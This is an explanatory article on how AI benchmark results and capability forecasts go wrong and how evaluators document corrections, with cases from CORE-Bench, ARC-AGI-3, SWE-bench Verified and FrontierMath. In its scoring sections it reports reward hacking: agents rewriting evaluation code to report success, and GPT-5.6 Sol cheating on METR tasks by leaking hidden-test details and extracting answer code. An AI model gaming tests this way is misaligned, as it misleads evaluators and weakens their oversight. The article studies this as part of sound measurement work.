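# Documenting changes to AI evaluation methods after a result or forecast proves wrong

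## What does it mean for an AI evaluation or forecast to be wrong?

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model. Most published evaluations are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, such as answer chemistry questions or repair a piece of software. A capability forecast is a prediction of what models will be able to do at a later date. Published evaluation results and forecasts regularly turn out to be wrong. Somebody discovers that a test question had no right answer or that the scoring software rejected good work, or the predicted year arrives and the models are far ahead of or behind the forecast. The evaluator or forecaster then usually changes the method, which changes the numbers, and anyone who relied on the old ones has to work out what happened. A notice of change is a dated public statement explaining what was changed in the method, why, and how this affected the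 numbers.

*Misprediction* can refer to any published evaluation result or forecast that later evidence shows to be wrong, but wrong test results and wrong forecasts need different treatment.

### How a task becomes a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets people compare models. GPQA-Diamond, a popular benchmark, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Few benchmarks are simpler, but Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects their results, found that four widely used software packages for GPQA-Diamond all ran the test differently.

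The differences begin with the prompt, the text that wraps each question. One package tells the model to think step by step, and another asks only for the final letter. The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks, runs it and collects its answers. If the model has to act over many steps, as in repairing a program, it also needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make much the same distinction but acknowledge that the boundary blurs in practice, since some benchmarks come with their own scaffold.

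The evaluator also has to choose how to sample the model's answers. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the evaluator must decide how many answers to draw, how much randomness to allow (the "temperature"), how much reasoning effort to permit, and how to combine the results. The default temperature in Epoch's four packages ranges from 0 to 1. When combining results, pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed, so the same runs can yield quite different scores.

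The larger question about these settings is how hard the evaluator tried to get the model's best performance. This effort, called elicitation, can involve prompts, tools, budget or training. Poor elicitation can give a badly wrong picture of what a model can do, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU.

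Even multiple-choice tests can be hard to score. Epoch AI's version of GPQA-Diamond gives credit only for correct answers in a prescribed format. Three older models scored between 13% and 15% on it, although blind guessing would earn 25%, so their scores reflected formatting as well as knowledge of science.

The harness now reports a fraction of correct answers, and that fraction is an estimate with noise in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for questions that are simply right or wrong. If a model gets a share p of n questions right,

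standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model that scores 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the standard error is sqrt(0.77 × 0.23/198), or about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, or roughly 71% to 83%. Epoch tested one model with different prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions it could not call those differences statistically significant. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Miller found that when questions are related, such as several about one passage of text, the true standard error can be three times what the formula gives.

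It also assumes that the reader cares about more than these particular questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates accuracy on the fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Error bars are wider for the second measure, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set. Few publications consider this distinction. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

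The last step is the claim someone writes about the number. "This model reasons like a graduate scientist" is a much stronger claim than "This model scored 77% on GPQA-Diamond with these settings", and it can be false even if every earlier step went well.

### Wrong measurements and wrong forecasts

A measurement is wrong when it misstates what the model did, or could do, at the time. The record shows what the model did, such as solving 80 of 200 tasks, but what it could have done has to be inferred from that record, and the inference depends on elicitation. Both are facts about a particular model at a particular moment, and the evaluator can often check them later by re-scoring or re-running. Re-scoring means applying a new scoring rule or answer key to existing runs, and requires the old logs. Re-running means having the model attempt the tasks again under the new method, and requires that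 the developer still offer the model. This is one good reason for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to ask evaluators to keep full logs along with the model version and every setting.

A forecast is wrong when the future differs from it. Work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, includes both measurements and forecasts. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In a post on the limits of the measure, one of its main authors at METR cites a measured horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. The measurement is loose, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The paper that introduced the measure also made a forecast, extending the trend of one doubling every six or seven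 months to project a horizon of one working month in 2030.

Suppose METR finds a bug in its scoring. It can recompute the 4 hours 49 minutes and publish a better figure for the same model. Suppose instead that models reach a one-month horizon well before 2030, or well after. There is nothing to recompute. The projection was a statement made on the evidence of its day, and to "correct" it later would just be writing down the outcome. What forecasters can do is leave the original on record, score it against events, and use the miss to forecast better next time. (One surprise doesn't refute a probability, either: events given a 20% chance ought to happen one time in five.)

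The two failures can combine because forecasts use measurements as inputs. If a measurement was wrong, the forecaster can correct it and issue a new forecast, but the old forecast keeps its original date and still counts as a miss.

### A model at 40% that users find far better

In an invented case, an evaluator reports that a new model solves 40% of a benchmark of 200 programming tasks. Within a month, users say it finishes about three-quarters of the programming jobs they give it. At least five things could explain the gap.

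Chance is the easiest explanation to check. With p = 0.4 and n = 200, the standard error is about 3.5 points and the 95% interval runs from 33% to 47%, so chance doesn't explain a result of 75%. If a second laboratory had reported 44%, chance would be the first explanation to consider. Running the model again settles the question, but it can take many runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, and found that a score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about nine runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36, according to a power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

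Weak elicitation leaves traces in the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. Runs break off at a token limit (a cap on how much text the model may process) or fill up with failed tool calls. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends pulling out such transcripts, along with suspiciously quick successes and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. A better test is to give the same model better tools or a larger budget on the same tasks without changing the scoring. If the score jumps, elicitation was probably weak. The evaluator should tune on tasks that don't count toward the final score, because otherwise the jump may only show that the new prompts fit those particular items.

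A scoring bug can give a zero to a good answer, in which case re-scoring the old runs raises the result without any new work by the model. Faulty questions can look like a scoring bug, but the problem is in the task itself. Strong models from different developers fail the same few questions, and an expert who reads those questions finds a wrong answer key or an impossible requirement.

A case from December 2025 had several of these causes. CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its creators had reported 42% for Claude Opus 4.5, using their standard scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and got 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* attributes that increase to the scaffold. It also reports that the graders had marked down valid answers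 on eight tasks, partly because the range of accepted values did not allow for tiny rounding differences, and that one further task was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. After the team corrected these problems, the score rose to 95%.

Chance does not plausibly explain the first jump, which was 36 points. The percentages on the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, imply 45 tasks, so a score of 42% has a standard error of about 7 points. The same setting can also suit one model and hold back the next. The earlier Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the old scaffold than with Claude Code, and the team was unsure why.

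Sometimes the testing was sound, but the benchmark measures something narrower than people assumed. The evaluator re-runs the invented benchmark, gets 40% again, and finds nothing wrong in the transcripts. The users bring different work, perhaps shorter jobs or jobs where a person is available to answer questions. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing it is supposed to represent. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and that about half of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. To test this explanation, the evaluator can run the model on a fair sample of the users' jobs in the same harness. If the model completes 75% of those jobs and 40% of the benchmark, both numbers are right and the claim needs rewording. If the model completes 45% of the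 jobs, the users' impression was wrong, possibly because people talk more about successes than failures.

A model can also score well and then disappoint. One cause is reward hacking, in which the model gets a passing score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. Kirgis and colleagues' examples include agents that read later versions of the code in a project's history and agents that rewrote the evaluation code to report success. Another cause is training on the test questions. To prevent this, evaluators use a held-out test set, which consists of tasks or answers they keep private so that no model can learn them. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a US government program from July 2026 that tests models this way.

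### Correction, improvement and replacement

When an evaluator changes its method, the published number changes, but outside readers can't tell from the number why the evaluator made the change. Different reasons for changing a method need different explanations.

A correction fixes a number that was wrong by the evaluator's own rules. Readers need to know what was wrong and which results were affected, and they should stop quoting the old figure. An improvement changes the method so that the test comes closer to measuring what people want to know, though the old number is still correct for the old method. The evaluator has to explain why the new method is better and how much of the change in scores comes from the method alone. Working that out usually takes a bridging run, which tests the same models with both methods. A replacement is a new test for use when a benchmark is saturated, meaning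 that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The old scores are still valid, and the evaluator has to explain what the new test measures and why its scores don't continue the old series.

CORE-Bench went through all three within days. Regrading eight tasks and removing one that no longer worked were corrections, and using a better scaffold was an improvement. The team then opened a private test set made from different papers, as it had planned to do once agents passed 80%. The leaderboard lists 42.22% and 77.78% as separate entries and shows 95.5% beside the latter as the result of manual validation. No other entry shows a manually checked score, so comparing the 95.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 62.22% partly compares grading methods.

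The International Network's guide suggests numbering versions as programmers do, changing the first digit for a redesign, the second for additions and adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. Some cases are harder to classify. The 42% was accurate for Opus 4.5 in that scaffold, but it was off by about half as a measure of what Opus 4.5 could do. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point that a token budget that cuts an agent short is a flaw in a test of general ability but only a condition of a test of that exact configuration. An evaluator who states the claim narrowly at the start will have less to correct later.

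### Who relies on the numbers

Buyers and researchers both rely on evaluation scores. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, arranged for NIST's AI centre to help it choose and interpret benchmarks before agencies deploy models, as FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported. For a buyer, the most harmful error is a score that is too high. Researchers use scores to decide which techniques are worth building on, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported gains of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

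An error that stays constant over the years does little harm to a forecast. According to METR, the trend changes little whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. An error confined to the longest tasks is worse. Only recent models can do those tasks, so the error could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

Governments both use and produce evaluation results. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST's centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the score reflects the capability), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility.

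Finally, developers use capability results to decide whether a model needs more safeguards before release. The dangerous error for them is a score that is too low, because a model that scores 40% but could score 80% may be released with safeguards meant for a much weaker model.

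## How far can scoring, prompting and sampling choices move a score?

An evaluator can move a model's score by anywhere from a fraction of a point to 80 points without changing the model or the tasks. The effect varies so much between benchmarks that it is hard to predict. Scoring choices are the easiest to study, because evaluators can often measure their effect by re-scoring existing runs.

### Scoring

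ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player, human or AI, sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives partial credit for each level by comparing the player's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1, h/a)²

ARC Prize squares the ratio of the human baseline's action count to the player's, so a player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level instead of 50%. Later levels also carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15. An agent that exactly matches the human baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck would therefore score 20% for the game. It would score 40% if all levels had equal weight, and 0 under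 an all-or-nothing rule.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best official score in the paper, 0.37%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. ARC Prize changed the scoring rule on April 14, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The change moved the baseline on each level from the second-best human to the median human and raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%.

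ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the scoring change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the old baseline impossible to reach, however well the player did afterwards. A player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one also couldn't get 100% for the game.

Squaring the ratio of human to model actions amplifies the effect of the new baseline. Suppose the second-best human needed 10 actions for a level, the median human 14 and the model 40. Switching the baseline from the second-best human to the median raises the model's credit for the same play from (10/40)², about 6%, to (14/40)², about 12%. ARC Prize put the net effect of its two changes at half a percentage point for both humans and AI and called it marginal, but the best model had scored less than that at launch.

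Changing the definition of success can move a score far more than changing how credit is divided. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two scores for the same programming work. A "basic" solve has to pass tests of the program's behaviour. A "tasteful" solve also has to meet standards of code quality, such as avoiding bloat and following the conventions of the existing code. Claude Opus 5 scores 62.1% on basic solves and 34.7% on tasteful ones. It leads the basic ranking but ties with two other models on the tasteful one.

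Software can't easily test for taste, so Senior SWE-Bench uses AI models as judges. It recently replaced its single judge with two models from different developers, whose marks it averages. Ehrenberg found that this lowered scores by around 4% on average and made the marks more consistent when the two models judged the same work again. It also reduces the worry that a judge favours models from its own developer. Epoch AI warns that when a benchmark uses a second model to grade the tested model, or to play a customer it has to help, the choice of that second model can have a sizable effect.

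Human judges can be stricter still. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three of the 12 software projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed code that models had written in Epoch's stored runs. They would have rejected many of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

Cheating poses a harder problem. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

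METR's standard rule counts such runs as failures, which gives a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Nobody knows whether the model would have succeeded if it had tried honestly, so scoring a cheating run as either a failure or a success assumes that an honest attempt would have had the same result. Discarding such runs avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon, which is why the interval is so wide.

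METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The result depends heavily on which runs METR detects as cheating and how it treats them, and 270 hours is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have changed the estimates. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

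Senior SWE-Bench also discards cheating runs, but loses less by doing so. It drops a task from the default leaderboard if a top model has no clean run on it. This removed 12 of its 100 tasks with one run per model, but only 5 with three runs.

### Prompts, tools and memory

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because it had seen how much a harness could change a score. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested these on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0.0% either way. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that such harnesses contain human knowledge about particular games, which doesn't carry over to new ones.

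Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed below 1% for a while. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% but GPT-5.6 Sol only 7.8%, and OpenAI objected to ARC Prize's test method. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to reason from scratch at each move.

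OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes runs with two features of OpenAI's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. One keeps the model's reasoning between steps, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of cutting it off. Neither contains information about the games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with both, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

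The 38.3% score is less comparable with the 7.8% score than it seems, since 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8 and OpenAI's title describes a tripling. The official score comes from semi-private games that ARC Prize does not release, so OpenAI presumably ran its test on the public ones. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, although the launch paper had described them as easier. Outsiders can't tell how much the choice of games contributed to the difference in scores.

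In September ARC Prize ran both kinds of harness itself, on the same semi-private games, for the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its Standard harness is a minimal interface in which the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

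| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The figures most people quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort levels. At equal effort, switching harnesses changes the score by 36 to 80 points. Effort level affects the score a great deal on the Standard harness but hardly at all on the Provider Adapter, so an evaluator who had tested only one harness would have misjudged how much extra reasoning helps. The Provider Adapter, which scored higher, also used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved.

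TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness is still large, at about 55 points, but the other 37 of the apparent 92 points came from switching harness.

Scaffolds also affect scores on programming benchmarks, though less dramatically. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI changed its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, called the result version 2.0.0 and re-ran key models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that performance improved "significantly", but the change log gives no scores from before and after. Epoch's default graph now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards, which stops readers from accidentally comparing old scores with new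 ones but also hides the size of the improvement. Because Epoch made all three changes at once, nobody can tell which one mattered most.

On the same benchmark, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found a gap in the same direction on a related test, where GPT-5.4 does better in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than in a scaffold that offers only a command line.

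A single line in the prompt can determine whether good work passes. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the project's tests, because it grades their work with the original ones. Without that warning, a model might sensibly rename a function, update the tests to match and then fail the original tests.

The way an evaluator connects to a model can also change its score, though this is easier to overlook. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differ by 23 percentage points between its own API and the standard one that most evaluators use. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API. With open models, many companies host the same model, and some do it badly. When Epoch AI tested several hosts, some refused requests under heavy load or cut answers short. Epoch counted the resulting errors as wrong answers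 in that experiment to show how much a careless evaluator could distort a score.

### Attempts, votes and repeated runs

The gap between pass@k (any of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all of them succeed) can be enormous. If the model solves a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The evaluator can also use majority voting, which means drawing several answers and scoring only the most common one. The table shows how five attempts affect the score on a task with a 30% success rate and on one with a 60% success rate. The majority-voting figures assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers are the same.

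| Success rate per attempt | pass@5 | Majority of 5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |

Voting across several attempts can raise a score when the model is usually right, but can lower it otherwise. The appropriate metric depends on the use. Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, suits a programmer whose tests reliably pick out a correct attempt. For a company that wants software to handle the same request correctly every time, pass^5 is more appropriate because it measures the chance that all five attempts succeed.

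A reader can't work out pass@5 for a whole benchmark from its average score. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task, pass@5 is 83% and pass^5 is 0.2%. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, both metrics are 30%. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases.

The tie on Senior SWE-Bench shows the same effect across three models instead of three attempts. Each model solved 33 of the 95 remaining tasks tastefully, or 34.7%. If all tasks were equally hard and the successes independent, 72% of the tasks would be solved by at least one model and 4% by all three. Because some tasks are harder for all three models, Ehrenberg's counts are 55 tasks (58%) and 13 tasks (14%).

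Unlike allowing repeated attempts, averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise in a score without changing its expected value. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond for this reason. ARC Prize uses a single run, so it is hard to interpret Astra's stranger results, such as scoring 35.2% with no reasoning but 17.5% with a little.

Reporting only the best run raises the score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five will be about 2.3 points above the average.

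Developers could use such tricks to flatter their models, so Epoch AI compared the GPQA-Diamond scores that developers published with its own measurements. It took one leading model from each of eight developers:

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
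| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch found no evidence that developers had inflated their scores by majority voting. (Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company endorsed.) These results are good evidence against large exaggerations but weaker evidence against small ones, because with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a published score would have to be off by roughly 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's, but the average gap is only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

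Large gaps occur even on GPQA-Diamond, which is about the most favourable case because it needs no tools or scaffold. Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but couldn't say which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

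### What to check before comparing two scores

Scores on the same benchmark can come from different sets of tasks, so this is the first thing to check. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These differences rarely matter. Leaving out Epoch's 16 tasks could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and Epoch calculates that it would move GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8% on another leaderboard. On ARC-AGI-3, however, public and semi-private scores are not interchangeable.

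The reader then needs the scoring rule and its version, including how it treated cheating runs and technical errors. If the model acts over many steps, the reader also needs a description of the harness, which includes the prompt, the tools and, most importantly, what the model can remember from one step to the next. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, memory mattered more than anything else. Every score should come with the reasoning effort and whether it describes one attempt, the best of several or a vote. For an open model, the reader also needs to know which company hosted it, because the host may not apply the effort that the evaluator requests. Epoch AI found that one host never received the reasoning setting for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, which therefore performed the same at all three effort levels.

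Limits on spending and run length can also affect a score. A general policy may not describe the limits used in a particular run, so readers should check what the evaluator did in that run. In the launch paper, ARC Prize stopped a model after five times as many actions as a human needed for a level, and acknowledged that this might lower scores somewhat. ARC Prize's policy also caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more, from about $17,000 to almost $50,000.

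If one of these settings differs or is missing, a gap of a few points between two models is very weak evidence that one is better. A 50-point gap may remain, as the one between Sol and Astra did, but only a run under matching conditions can show how much of it is real.

### Best performance or a common setup?

Evaluators disagree about whether a model's score, if they can publish only one, should be the best performance anyone can get from it or its performance in a setup that is the same for all models. More openness about settings would not settle this disagreement.

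The main argument for a common setup is that scores from tailored ones reflect the engineers' work as well as the model's ability. A developer with more staff or a bigger budget can tune its harness for longer, and some of that tuning will fit only the benchmark. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models and warns that customising it for each one invites overfitting. The official SWE-bench leaderboard has a "Bash Only" section that uses the same small agent for every model. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed its new results partly because the models' developers had not produced them.

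OpenAI replies that a benchmark never measures a model alone. Even if every model is tested with the same setup, that setup has to handle memory somehow, and its method may suit one developer's models better than another's. Part of the argument over Sol was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's models already had. If it did, the shared setup favored Anthropic's models.

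François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he still rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general-purpose settings that every API customer can use, even if they differ between developers, as long as the evaluator reports the settings and the cost.

This distinction is sensible, but it will shift, because a technique that counts as outside help this year may be an ordinary API feature next year. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicts that developers will build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their own products, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and became part of OpenAI's o1. According to TNW, Nvidia has already built a harness that took Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

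ARC Prize now plans to publish both results with clear labels, which is probably best for a benchmark with the budget for two sets of runs. If an evaluator has the budget for only one, the choice should depend on the claim the result is meant to support. A buyer comparing two models on equal terms needs the common setup. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs the best performance that a serious effort can produce, because a low score in a minimal harness is weak evidence that a model can't do something. Sol's score of 7.8% looked like a failure to understand the games, but it may have been low in large part because the model couldn't remember them.

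## What should be done when the test questions or answer keys are faulty?

Even a carefully run test gives a wrong score if its questions or answer key are wrong. In 2026 Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in its own mathematics benchmark, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a leading programming benchmark were broken. An evaluator can repair faulty items, remove them or abandon the benchmark. To get the new score right, the evaluator has to check the items that models pass as well as the ones they fail.

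### How faults arise

SWE-bench and the benchmarks derived from it use real bug reports from software projects. The model gets the report and the old code, and must write a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. The project's developers wrote those tests for their own fix, so the tests can fail a different solution that works just as well.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails. OpenAI calls such tests narrow, and it calls tests wide if they check for work the description didn't request. For example, one task from the mathematics library SymPy came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the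 description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Narrow tests, wide tests and wrong answer keys all lower scores. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a project whose code treated "is not one of" as "is one of". The benchmark's tests contain the same mistake, so a correct program fails them.

Lenient tests raise scores. Another task from that audit is to let users of a forum program register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature.

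Leaked solutions also raise scores. A model may have seen the solution in training or may look it up during the test. Leaks can hide other faults, too. One task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Passing a task like this is better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

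### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, which the grader compares with the key. The answers are hard to guess, so a capable model will usually lose a point when the key is wrong and will almost never gain one.

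Epoch AI had a random subsample of problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. In October 2025, its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and cautiously assumed an error rate of 10%. It concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. That conclusion depended on the error rate, which turned out to be about four times the assumed 10%.

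On May 11, 2026, Epoch added a warning to its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. It promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. For the next month, readers at least knew that the published scores were unreliable, though not by how much.

The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on June 12. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) and left 338 in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar.

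Secondary sources give a few systems' scores on both versions. In the figures below, GPT-5.5 Pro's old scores come from Tech Jacks Solutions. The rest come from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied that draws on a third-party leaderboard.

| System | Problems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% ± 7.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tier 4 | 40% | 78.0% ± 6.5 |
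| Google's AI co-mathematician | Tier 4 | 48% | 75.6% ± 6.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 87.7% ± 1.9 |

These comparisons are rough. Google's system ran on version 1 without the computing limits applied to the other models, and Tech Jacks Solutions warns that the method behind GPT-5.5 Pro's old scores is unconfirmed.

GPT-5.5's scores make it doubtful that the corrections explain the whole increase. Its old Tier 4 score corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems. If it failed all 19 problems that Epoch later corrected or removed, it solved 17 of the 29 untouched problems, or 59%. Even if it solved those 17 again and all 12 corrected problems, it would score only 71% on version 2. If it solved the corrected problems at the same rate as the untouched ones, it would score about 59%, well short of 72.5%.

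Some of the remaining gap could be luck, since Tier 4 is small and a model can solve different problems each time it is run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, solved six problems in each of two runs but only eight different problems in total, so it solved just four of them both times. Different settings may also have contributed. The corrections clearly raised scores by a lot, but 37 points probably overstates their effect on GPT-5.5.

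### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was made to correct the original SWE-bench, which had many unfair tests and vague task descriptions. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown.

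OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the tasks (59.4%). By OpenAI's percentages, 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and 7 had other faults.

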